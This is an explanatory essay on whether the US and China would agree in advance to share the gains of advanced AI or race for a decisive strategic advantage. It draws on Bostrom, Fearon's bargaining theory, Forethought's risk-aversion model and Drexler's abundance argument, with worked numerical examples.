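# Would a rival power share the gains of advanced AI or race for a decisive advantage?

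## What are the states racing for, and what would they share?

Advanced AI might give the first state that builds it the power to dominate every other state. Some people who take this prospect seriously conclude that their own country should build it first. Others think rivals would do better to agree on how to divide the gains before anyone knows who will win. Nearly every version of this debate is about the United States and China, though the reasoning would apply to any two powers close to the lead.

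Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to get the dominant position first, or to deny it to a rival. The leader is the state ahead at any moment, and the laggard is the state behind.

### A lead large enough to dominate

The usual name for the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other power large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.) Bostrom wrote about "projects" rather than states, but he expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that looked close to success. The people who build a technology do not always control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators,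 but the US military and the government above it made the decisions.

A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than ordinary superiority. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars the United States failed to win despite being the stronger side by every measure. Iraq is arguable, since Saddam Hussein's government did fall. But toppling a government is much easier than settling a country's future, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could settle the future of every country.

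Being able to destroy a rival isn't enough for domination either. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that domination may also require safety from any present or future attack. A state that can destroy its enemy's cities but would lose its own in retaliation does not dominate that enemy. The advantage also depends on the opposition, so an arsenal that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now.

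The nearest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been in a position to get one. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The United States did neither. One reason Bostrom gives for why a state in that position might hold back is that conquering the world by nuclear war would have been ruinous even for the winner. A state that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone or destroying anything, would not have that reason. An ordinary military lead improves a state's odds in a destructive war, but a large enough technological lead might let it win with almost no losses.

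In Bostrom's account, such a gap could come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes very rapid once AI does the research that improves AI. Each better AI is also a better AI researcher, so a modest head start can become a huge one. Suppose a project needs nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that drives most of its own improvement, and only three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence while its rival was still three months away from the faster phase. A six-month lead would not be unusual. In six strategic technology races of the twentieth century, by Bostrom's rough count, the nearest follower trailed by between one month (putting a person in space) and sixty months (missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads).

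The leader would also gain many new technologies beyond AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress, including in weapons, in less than ten years. Mateusz doubts that the United States could in practice get a decisive advantage this way, but governments can still race for one even if it is unattainable.

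### What an agreement could divide

A sharing agreement is a commitment made in advance to divide future resources or power, whoever gets ahead. People have proposed several rather different kinds.

The most literal form of sharing is to divide resources. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a deal in which the United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources while both are still unsure which of them would otherwise take everything. Much of this wealth would lie off the Earth, in sunlight captured in space, in asteroids, and perhaps eventually around other stars. That makes the bargain easier, because neither side has to hand over anything it already holds, and a minority share of so large a total could exceed everything either state has today.

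A guarantee of sovereignty is harder to quantify. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the two states promising that whoever wins will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. A government afraid of conquest might value that promise more than any number of asteroids. The winner would also have to give up a lot, because a state that really can't interfere with its main rival no longer dominates the world.

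An agreement might instead share access to the technology. Ronald Reagan proposed something similar at the Reykjavík summit in 1986, when he offered to share with the Soviet Union whatever the United States developed under its missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse. As Bostrom tells it, Gorbachev could not believe that the Americans would hand over their most advanced military research when they wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows.

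Or the parties could share a say over how anyone uses the technology. The United States proposed something like this for nuclear weapons in 1946. Under the Baruch plan it would have given up its monopoly, and an international agency under the United Nations would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on the subject, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted, and refused. (A seat at the table is worth little to a state that expects to lose every vote.)

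These forms differ in when the sharing happens. A state that promises resources or sovereignty has to deliver them only after it wins the race. Shared access and joint control, if they worked, would prevent any single state from winning. Forethought mentions one such arrangement, Goldstein and Salib's proposal that the major powers develop frontier AI jointly.

A sharing agreement is also distinct from a pause, though one treaty might contain both. A pause limits development but doesn't divide the gains, so states can still compete for all of them when it ends. The two can work together, since a state that is behind has less reason to catch up if it is guaranteed a share. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leader could keep its lead by agreement, and use it to go slowly through the most dangerous period, if it could credibly promise to share power and benefits afterwards.

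Aid given after victory differs from a deal made before it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead and then distribute the benefits "to a wider and wider group of countries" (quoted by Mateusz) in exchange for supporting its strategy. That offer may be generous, but the coalition would set the terms, and a country outside it would have nothing left to bargain with. Forethought compares the timing to insuring a house against lightning, where the homeowner and the insurer can make a deal that suits both only before the house is hit.

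### Why rivals miss deals that suit them both

International relations has an older version of this puzzle, about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) reasoned that because war brings losses whoever wins, both sides would have done better to accept the final result without fighting. Before a war starts, there should therefore be some settlement that both sides prefer to war, and the puzzle is why they don't reach it. Each side's expectation of gaining by fighting doesn't explain this, because they could have bargained for the same expected gain and avoided the losses.

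In Fearon's example, two states bargain over $100. They can instead go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each state, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. The room for a deal equals the $40 they would together spend on war. Fearon adds that some room would remain even if war cost nothing, provided both states were risk-averse. This point matters more for AI than the example does.

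Risk aversion means preferring a certain amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Almost anyone with $50,000 in savings would refuse a coin toss that would either double the money or take all of it, even though they would lose nothing on average. Their savings would pay the rent if they lost their job, while a second $50,000 would go on things they can do without. Bostrom thinks governments are usually risk-averse too, and that a state would not normally stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much.

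So why do rational states still fight? Fearon offered three reasons.

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. If both feel sure of winning, both will hold out for at least $80 of the $100, and no split can satisfy them. Frank talk would fix this, except that each has a reason to misrepresent its position for the sake of better terms, so neither can trust what it hears.
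- **Inability to commit.** A deal that both sides want can fail because one of them will later have both the power and a reason to break it. This is a commitment problem. No court or police force stands above states to hold them to their word.
- **A prize that cannot be divided.** Only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain. Fearon found this the least convincing of the three, because most disputes have many parts and states can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. Mafia bosses, Fearon notes, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two kings could toss a coin for a throne and spare themselves the war, if only the loser of the toss could be trusted not to fight anyway.

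All three carry over to an AI race. States hide strategic research. The United States concealed the Manhattan Project from the Soviet Union while the two were allies, and British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, years before academics discovered them independently. An advance in algorithms is easier to hide than a weapons test. Commitment looks like an even bigger problem, because the winner of an AI race would be too strong for anyone to punish for breaking a promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's account to AI, puts the most weight on this problem.

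World dominance is indivisible, since two states can't both have it, but they could divide what they would want it for (wealth, safety, influence over the future). However, the winner would hold all of these, and the loser would get a share only if the winner chose to give it one. Dividing the benefits is therefore a commitment problem of the kind Powell describes.

The comparison with war is loose in places, partly because a state can race without fighting. In a later draft, *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) modelled building weapons and attacking with them as separate choices, and the two are also separate in an AI race. A state could win and then decline to dominate anyone, much as the United States did in 1945. Because a laggard might lose the race and keep its independence, the no-deal outcome (what a state can expect without an agreement) is less clear than in Fearon's coin-flip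 war.

A peace settlement avoids a war and all its losses, but a sharing agreement might leave both states developing AI at full speed. It would then spare them very little except the gamble over who wins, so the case for it would rest entirely on their dislike of gambles. The case is stronger if the race is dangerous and the agreement slows it down. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, stresses that races for new technologies carry different kinds of risk from competitions to accumulate more of the existing weapons.

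### From collaboration to a guaranteed fifth

The argument for sharing comes partly from a narrower worry about safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, each with a reason to skimp on precautions to finish first. In the model, more enmity between the teams can raise the risk of disaster.

Bostrom's book, a year later, treated collaboration as a remedy and already contained two parts of the later argument. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter on it, Bostrom thought it best to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, and expected compromise to be easier because each extra unit of resources matters less to people than the last. For the time being, Bostrom proposed a modest "common good principle", under which superintelligence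 should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. One member of the reading group objected that everyone would endorse the principle beforehand, but any party that then got ahead would be unlikely to share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this idea to the United States and China. They write that both could agree to bind themselves in advance, because each values a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence more than a 20% chance of controlling all of them. They discuss this under the "veil of ignorance", the philosophical term for choosing rules before you know your own place under them. Elsewhere they argue that a state that expects to win should likewise prefer 80% of a very large total to an 80% chance of everything and a 20% chance of nothing.

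The averages in each pair are identical. The preference doesn't depend on the agreement saving money or preventing a disaster, so it comes from risk aversion alone. It holds only for states that are as cautious with power and resources as most people are with their savings. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept the reading group's objection that the winner will no longer have an incentive to share once superintelligence exists. Forethought has since built a numerical model of the smallest guaranteed share a cautious state would accept.

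## Why would a state prefer a guaranteed share to a chance of everything?

In a model Forethought published in March 2026, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources today. If they make no agreement, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. If they agree, they can divide the 10,000 units however they like.

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning. Racing then gives each about 5,000 units on average, while an equal split gives each 5,000 for certain. A state that cared only about averages would be indifferent. Forethought instead assumes that both states have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. Growing from 10 units to 100 is as valuable as growing from 1,000 to 10,000, even though the second increase is a hundred times larger.

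### What the race is worth

A convenient score gives each outcome one point for every tenfold step above 1 unit (the base-10 logarithm). One unit scores 0, 10 units score 1, 100 score 2, and 10,000 score 4. If the United States has a probability p of winning, it can work out the value of the race in three steps.

1. Winning scores 4 and losing scores 0.
2. The average score is therefore 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is 4p.
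3. A guaranteed amount r scores log₁₀(r). To be as good as the race, it must score 4p, so r = 10^(4p).

China wins whenever the United States does not, so its probability of winning is 1 − p and the same steps give 10^(4(1 − p)). These two amounts are the states' certainty equivalents, meaning the guaranteed amount that each state values exactly as much as its gamble.

At even odds, p is one half, and both certainty equivalents are 10², or 100 units. An equal split would give each side fifty times that. Each side would prefer an agreement to the race if it got slightly more than 100 units. That takes up 200 of the 10,000 units and leaves a surplus of 9,800, which Forethought describes as the most the two sides together would give up to get a deal. They could bargain over the surplus or use part of it for things they both value.

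Any split between 1% and 99% would leave both states better off than racing. That range is much wider than in Fearon's war over $100, even though racing costs nothing in this model and the states gain from a deal only because they are risk-averse.

An even chance of 10,000 units is worth only 100 because a state has much more to lose from the gamble than to gain. If a state that already has its 5,000 units gambled them and won, it would double its resources but gain only 0.3 points. If it lost, it would be left with 1 unit and lose 3.7 points, about twelve times as much as it stood to gain.

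Still, 100 units is ten times what each side has today, so these states would rather race than stay as they are, even under a treaty that froze both of them at 10 units. In a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), a short forum summary of the paper, one reader thought that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate on superintelligence at all, they should agree not to build it until there was a broad consensus on how to do so safely. Waiting is the worst option in the model because the only risk included is losing the race. The model leaves out accidents, which are the reader's reason for waiting.

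### The same preference without logarithms

Jensen's inequality explains in general why risk-averse states prefer the split. If each extra unit is worth less to you than the one before, you would rather receive the average payoff of a gamble for certain than take the gamble. This is why the saver with $50,000 refuses the coin toss.

So two risk-averse rivals can always find a deal that both prefer to a race like this one. One such deal guarantees each state the average of what it would get by racing. The two averages add up to what the winner and loser would have held between them, so there is enough to give both states their share. Each state prefers that guaranteed share to the gamble. Forethought compares the arrangement to mutual insurance, in which people pay into a common pot that compensates whoever suffers a loss.

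Jensen's inequality doesn't determine how much the states gain, and sometimes the gain is small. In another of Forethought's examples, two parties know that one of them will end up with 100 units and the other with 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. Each party's utility is the square root of its resources, so the gamble has an average utility of 7.5 (halfway between 10 and 5), the same as a guaranteed 56 units or so. Pooling everything would give each of them 62.5 units, an improvement of about 11%. With logarithmic utility the improvement would be 25%, still far less than fiftyfold. Most of the difference from the fiftyfold case comes from how much the loser keeps, which in this example is a quarter of what the winner gets.

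### How much the loser keeps

At even odds and with logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is the square root of the product of the two outcomes. In the original model that is √(10,000 × 1), or 100. If victory is less decisive, so that the total stays at 10,000 but the loser keeps 1,000 and the winner gets 9,000, each side values the race at √(9,000 × 1,000), or 3,000. Together they then need 6,000 to agree, and the surplus falls to 4,000.

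| Loser keeps | Winner gets | Each side values the race at | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 9,990 | 316 | 9,368 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 995 | 8,010 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,899 | 202 |

The average outcome of the race is 5,000 units in every row. A more decisive advantage makes sharing more attractive to a risk-averse state. You might have expected the opposite, since a more decisive advantage is also a bigger prize. But going from the fourth row to the first gives the winner only 11% more, while it leaves the loser with a thousandth as much. The fear of losing grows much faster than the appeal of winning. (The temptation for the winner to break its promise grows too, and that is the main difficulty with the whole argument.)

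The rows also describe different kinds of defeat. A state that falls from 10 units to 1 has suffered something like conquest or collapse. One that keeps its 10 units has lost nothing but gets none of the new wealth. In the fourth row, the loser ends up a hundred times richer than it is today, although the winner is nine times richer still. A state's interest in an agreement therefore depends heavily on how it expects a victorious rival to behave. If it expects to keep its territory and share in the growth even after losing, it has much less reason to want an agreement and would demand at least 30% of the total rather than 1%.

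In this model, the side expected to be more generous in victory has to offer its rival a larger share to get a deal. Suppose both sides expect that a victorious United States would leave China 1,000 units, while a victorious China would leave the United States only 1. China would then refuse any guaranteed share below about 3,160 units, but the United States would settle for 95.

### What both sides have to believe

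The result depends on four assumptions. Forethought states the first three when setting up the model and discusses the fourth at length as a problem of enforcement.

- Both states expect that, without an agreement, the race will have a single winner.
- Both agree on each side's chance of being that winner.
- Both are risk-averse about how many resources they end up with.
- Both expect the other to keep the agreement.

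The first assumption can be weakened a good deal. Suppose the two states see only an even chance that anyone wins outright, and expect to end up with 5,000 units each without any agreement if no one does. The race is then worth about 707 units to each of them, and the surplus is still around 8,600. Even if they put the chance of a single winner at one in ten, a surplus of about 3,200 remains, because each state would still give up some of its expected gains to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of ending up with almost nothing.

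The second assumption requires only that the two sides agree on the odds, which need not be even. Lopsided odds shrink the surplus but do not remove it.

The argument depends most on the fourth. A promise of 5,000 units is worth fifty times as much as racing only if the winner will hand them over. Forethought is unsure whether any mechanism could ensure this, though more hopeful than not. Another of finm's readers suggested that the United States and China avoid the problem by jointly building a single superintelligence aligned to "the good", reasoning that they might need to build such a system anyway to enforce any other kind of deal.

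Another simplification, which Forethought doesn't list, is that the total is 10,000 units whether or not the states agree, so an agreement neither slows growth nor prevents any destruction.

### Do states have diminishing returns?

The third assumption, risk aversion, is easier to defend for individuals than for states. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. They think most people feel much the same about wealth. They conclude that while nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, or where, nearly everyone should want something like an insurance scheme to redistribute part of the gains.

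Bostrom made this argument earlier, on a larger scale, in *Superintelligence*. The observable universe has more galaxies than the Earth has people, so if nobody else lives out there, everyone could have at least one. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies.

A government would presumably meet its most urgent needs first, and an estimate by Bostrom and colleagues suggests how much growth that might take. Paying everyone in the world a basic income of $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output would require an economy fifty to seventy-five times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. In Forethought's model, the total grows by a factor of five hundred. If world output grew by that much, the same basic income would cost less than 1% of it. A small share of such an economy would cover most of what governments argue about paying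 for today, and further resources would go to projects that no government currently has.

Losing the race, however, would leave urgent needs unmet. A state that falls from 10 units to 1 can no longer pay for its pensions or its army, and it might also lose its independence. The people who make the decision would probably lose their positions too. I think this asymmetry is the best reason to expect a state to be cautious.

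That doesn't show that states value resources logarithmically. Forethought bases the logarithm on the assumption that the United States and China care about the order of magnitude of what they control, which is plausible but hasn't been measured. The examples about lives and galaxies rely on what ordinary people would choose, and people who rise to the top of a great power may have an unusual appetite for power. Some aims, such as outranking a rival, don't have diminishing returns of this kind.

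Logarithmic utility could also understate the case for sharing. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that giving 0.1% of its output as foreign aid would provide everyone in the world with an excellent quality of life. They suggest that in an extreme case it might hardly matter whether the state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%, as long as it gave something. With logarithmic utility, each of those tenfold increases would benefit the recipients equally. So Bostrom and colleagues must have in mind needs that a fixed amount can satisfy completely, and a state with only such needs would have even less use for a second 5,000 units.

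### Drexler's argument from abundance

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that the gains from advanced AI would be so large that states should have less motive to take all of them. He first made the argument in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), and then in an essay with the same title (Drexler, 2024). The name comes from "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A "Paretotopian" outcome is one that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

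If total wealth grows enough, even a very unequal division can leave both sides much better off than they are now. Suppose two parties each hold half a unit. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15 units, far less than it started with. With the same split after thousandfold growth, the other party has 100 units, two hundred times what it started with.

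Drexler adds that a party that tries to take nearly everything will provoke resistance, and may lose what it would have got from a fair division. The extra gain from success is small compared with that loss, so each party does best by aiming for a division the others will regard as reasonably fair.

If utility is logarithmic, a larger total does not make the extra gain worth less. Taking 90% instead of half multiplies a party's resources by 1.8, which is worth the same whether the total is one and a half units or a thousand. Drexler concedes this in a footnote but replies that logarithmic utility is unrealistic over such a wide range. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. The claim that abundance makes states less greedy therefore requires stronger diminishing returns than Forethought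 assumes.

The part of the argument about risk still holds with logarithmic utility. Suppose that a party whose grab fails ends up back where it started, with none of the growth. If the total grows by only 50%, trying for 90% is worthwhile unless the chance of failure is above 59%. If the total grows a thousandfold, that threshold falls to about 8%, because a successful grab adds the same utility over the guaranteed share in both cases, but a failed one forfeits much more growth.

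The results of Forethought's model are similarly mixed. With logarithmic utility, a larger total makes states more willing to share only if the loser would miss out on the increase. If the loser keeps only 1 unit, the smallest guaranteed share each side would accept at even odds is 1% of a total of 10,000 units, but 0.1% of a total of 1,000,000. If the loser always keeps a tenth of the total, each side would insist on 30% however large the total becomes.

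Drexler says that the argument applies to a single decision about the whole expansion, not to a series of small ones. World economic growth has typically been around 3.5% a year. At that rate the economy takes about twelve years to grow by half and two centuries to grow a thousandfold, so no past government has had to plan for thousandfold growth. A very fast expansion would bring it within a government's planning horizon. However, leaders who thought only a year or two ahead, and bargained again each time, might still face a series of choices like the one over 50% growth, where greed is the better strategy. Leaders would also have to believe in the expansion beforehand, and in 2018 Drexler thought that policymakers could not yet seriously discuss such prospects.

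The most serious objection concerns security. A state might be content with 10% of a vast total and still fear a neighbour that has the other 90%. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that abundance addresses motivation but not security, and proposes that states use their new productive capacity to build defences strong enough to make attack pointless, with enough transparency for each to check that the others aren't preparing to strike. If that worked, one state's wealth need not threaten another. Drexler asserts that defence can be stable even when resources are very unequal, but leaves the full case to further work. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to these writings, lists how such a world might go badly wrong among the questions that Drexler says little about, and raises the question of what concrete steps would lead towards it.

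The same objection applies to Forethought's figures, which imply that at even odds each side would accept anything above 1% of the total. A state that took 100 units while its rival took 9,900 would be ten times richer than it is today, but it might be unable to defend any of that wealth. If security depends on relative strength, a state would have to insist on a share large enough to protect itself, which could be far more than 1%.

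## Which aims would make a state gamble instead?

Nobody has measured how states value resources, so the logarithm in Forethought's model is a guess. We can see how much depends on it by keeping the same race (an even chance of 10,000 units or 1) and changing only what the states want.

The square root also has diminishing returns, but weaker ones. Winning scores 100 and losing scores 1, so the race scores 50.5 on average. A guaranteed 50.5², or about 2,550 units, gives the same score. Two such states need about 5,100 units between them, which leaves a surplus of about 4,900. Both can still gain from a deal, but each now needs at least about a quarter of the total rather than a hundredth.

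If utility is linear, so that every unit is worth as much as the last, each side values the race at its average payoff of about 5,000 units. An equal split is worth the same, so sharing produces no surplus. If utility rises as the square of resources, each side demands about 7,071 units to give up the race, and no split of 10,000 can give both that much.

| How utility rises with resources | Value of half the total, compared with winning | Each side demands | Surplus |
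|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 92% | 100 | 9,800 |
| Square root | 71% | 2,550 | 4,900 |
| Linear | 50% | 5,000 | 0 |
| Square | 25% | 7,071 | None (4,142 short) |

Losing is worth almost nothing on any of these curves, so an even chance of winning is worth about half as much as winning. A state therefore prefers the equal split whenever half the resources would give it more than half of what it wants.

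### From curves to aims

A government that mainly wants security and prosperity fits the first two rows, because the second half of such a large total would add much less to either than the first half would.

Some moral and ideological projects can use any quantity of resources. If a government wanted as many people as possible to live under its faith or political system in settlements around other stars, the second half of the resources would support as many people as the first. Forethought notes that impartial moral values may scale more linearly with resources than other preferences. A state with such aims could therefore be readier to gamble than one that only wants to be rich and safe.

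Forethought also gives such a state a reason for caution. If it is unsure that its values are right, it should prefer a future where people with different values could trade with each other to one shaped only by its own values. But a government that wants every star for its project probably has few such doubts.

The last row describes the aim closest to valuing dominance for its own sake. A government that wants no equals may see little value in holding half the world's power, because a rival would hold the other half.

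The two sides needn't have the same aims. If one has linear utility and the other logarithmic, the first demands 5,000 units and the second 100, which again leaves a surplus of about 4,900. Even a state on the square curve could make a deal with a logarithmic one, since their demands of 7,071 and 100 total less than 10,000. Farmers make similar deals when they sell a crop before the harvest to a speculator who minds the risk less. One cautious state can be enough for an agreement, although it may have to accept a much smaller share. Each side then has a reason to exaggerate its appetite for risk, so states hide their aims from each other too.

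A government may have several of these aims at once. It might care a great deal about avoiding ruin and, beyond that, want as much as possible for an unlimited project. A modest guaranteed minimum could give such a state most of the benefit of a deal. If the two sides guaranteed the loser 500 units and raced for the rest, a state with logarithmic utility would gain nearly four-fifths as much as it would from an equal split.

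### Gains measured against a rival

All four curves are based on the assumption that a state cares only about its own total. Two schools of international relations disagreed about that assumption in the 1980s. Liberal institutionalists held that institutions could help states cooperate wherever both would gain. Realists, who stress that no higher authority protects states, replied that a state must also consider how much the other side gains. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, wrote that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?", because the state that gains more may use its advantage to damage or destroy the other.

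Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this into an argument that states will refuse even very profitable cooperation if they expect their partners to profit more. In his formula, a state's utility is its own payoff minus k times the gap between its partner's payoff and its own, where k measures how much the state minds the gap. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that the formula allows cooperation that the argument rules out. If k is 0.7, a state that expects 25 units while its partner gets 60 has a utility of 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. This is above zero, so the state would cooperate even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

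The extreme case is a state that cares only about how much more it has than its rival. Winning is worth 9,999 and losing is worth −9,999, so a race with even odds averages zero, the same as an equal split. Any other split puts one side behind, and that side would rather race. Both would therefore accept only an equal split, which leaves neither better off than racing. Insurance can't help them because every gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

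Shared losses would not deter two states that care only about the gap between them, either. A disaster that left both with nothing would make that gap zero, which is what they expect the race to be worth anyway. They would care about the danger only if it were likely to hurt one of them more.

It's hard to believe that any government is quite like this. Grieco thought that only some states want to widen a gap in their own favour, and that what all states have in common is a fear of falling behind. He called them "defensive positionalists". The distinction matters a great deal here. Suppose a state minds being behind but gets nothing from being ahead. The race gives it an even chance of trailing by 9,999 units, an average deficit of about 5,000. It would accept any guaranteed share above 2,500, since it would then trail by less than 5,000 for certain. Two purely defensive states could agree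 on anything between a quarter and three-quarters. (Grieco's formula doesn't capture this, because it rewards a lead as much as it penalises a deficit. Under the formula both sides would demand half, whatever the value of k.)

Most governments presumably care about both their own resources and how they compare with their rivals. Suppose a state scores one point for each tenfold increase in its own resources, plus one point for each factor of ten by which it leads its rival, or minus one for each factor of ten by which it trails. Winning scores 8, losing scores −4, and the race averages 2. The state would need a guaranteed share of about 950 units to match that average, while a state that ignored its rival would need only 100. Caring about relative position therefore narrows the range of possible deals, but most of that range remains.

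In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that the problem of relative gains is a commitment problem. A state with ordinary aims worries about a rival's larger gain only because the rival can't promise not to use it for threats or extortion later. Powell had modelled problems of this kind in 1991. Fearon adds that the danger blocks an agreement only if the two sides can't divide the gains so as to preserve the balance between them. Grieco had answered an earlier version of this point in 1993, writing that states do sometimes receive unequal gains and that it's implausible to expect them to routinely solve the problem by bargaining.

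European monetary cooperation offers some support to each of them. An early attempt at economic and monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976, apparently because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much. Its successor, the European Monetary System, aimed for a better balance of gains and losses, and special subsidies helped to attract Italy and Ireland. However, none of these states feared being conquered by the others, so the case is weak evidence of whether subsidies could reassure a state that did.

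Fearon also allows for an exception that could matter for AI. If states are very risk-averse and can't predict which of them an agreement will strengthen, they might prefer no agreement to any division of the gains. A treaty that required both sides to open their laboratories might have this effect, since neither would know beforehand which would learn more.

Snidal (1991) showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less with more than two. One plausible reason is that a state that refuses a profitable deal with one rival may fall behind all the others. A contest between the United States and China is close to the two-state case, where cooperation is hardest.

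Lieshout mainly criticized Grieco for ignoring what happens without an agreement. A state threatened with destruction will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Losing the AI race might be almost as bad as destruction, so a state could sign an unequal deal even if it hated the terms.

Hard bargaining can also look like an appetite for risk. American officials in the 1950s seemed to prefer an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine with the Soviet Union. Fearon thinks President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw the arms race as costly but were holding out for better terms. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. In Fearon's model, the incentive to hold out is stronger the longer both sides expect an agreement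 to last. A permanent division of the gains from AI would be an extreme case, so even two cautious states might race for some time while each waited for the other to back down.

### When equality feels like a loss

A government's attitude to risk may also depend on what it compares the outcome with. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and take more risks when they see themselves as losing. In one of their experiments, 80% of people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a guaranteed loss of 3,000.

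Lieshout applies the same pattern to states and derives it from diminishing returns. But diminishing returns alone would make a state cautious about losses too, so the pattern must also depend on the reference point from which the state measures gains and losses.

Suppose a state feels gains and losses in proportion to their square roots, with losses counting double. If it compares outcomes with the 10 units it holds today, nearly all of them are gains, and it will accept a guaranteed share of about 2,200 instead of racing. If it feels entitled to the whole 10,000, an equal split is a certain loss of 5,000, while the race offers an even chance of losing nothing, so it will race unless it is guaranteed at least 7,500. Two states that both thought this way could not agree on any split.

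A country long used to being first might well see equality as a loss. Some political scientists have used prospect theory to explain why declining powers take risks that look reckless. Rose McDermott applied it to Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in 1980, which she saw as the gamble of a president who was already losing. Jack Levy thought the theory useful but warned that it is hard to establish a government's reference point without inferring it from the decision that needs explaining. The experiments behind the theory also test individuals, whereas foreign policy usually comes out of argument within a group.

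Declining powers may have simpler reasons to gamble than the aversion to loss that prospect theory describes. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, an American embargo was running down its oil supply, so its chances worsened each month it waited. Prospect theory seems more useful as a warning about how to present an agreement. Negotiators would do better to compare each side's share with what it has now than with what it might have won.

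### Whose aims count?

A state's leaders decide whether to gamble, and a leader may gain more from victory or lose less from defeat than everyone else. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) measures this as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A ratio of one means the leader faces the same trade-off as the country. A ratio above one means the leader has more to gain relative to the risk, perhaps in plunder, fame or power. The ratio can also fall below one, for example if an elected leader expects to lose office after a defeat.

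In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's wealth. A leader will attack if the ratio of their share of the gains to their share of the losses is above 1.5. Two unbiased leaders, each with a ratio of 1, stay at peace. If one leader has a ratio of 3 and the other is unbiased, the unbiased leader pays 10 to avoid a war and the other accepts. If both have a ratio of 3, no payment can prevent war, even though both know the odds and could commit to peace.

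Citizens might even choose a biased leader on purpose. In the example, the country with the aggressive leader is 10 units richer and doesn't have to fight. This works only if the other country doesn't do the same. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, which later extended the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, concludes that a country able to choose its leader will always pick one biased towards war.

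The same gap between leader and country can appear in an AI race. Suppose a country with logarithmic utility would fall to 1 unit if it lost, but its leader could flee abroad with a fortune and live as though the country had kept 100. The leader would then demand 1,000 units to give up the race, ten times what the citizens would accept. Two such leaders could still agree, since they need only 2,000 units between them. A leader who expected to lose office for signing a compromise would be a greater obstacle. More resources for the country might not make up for that loss, and a rival would have to offer something that helped the leader personally.

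The owners of AI companies have more reason than most citizens to tell their government that the race is winnable. Their companies can profit by selling to the government during the race, whoever eventually wins. The owners would suffer from a national defeat along with everyone else in the country, but an agreement that slowed development would hurt them in particular.

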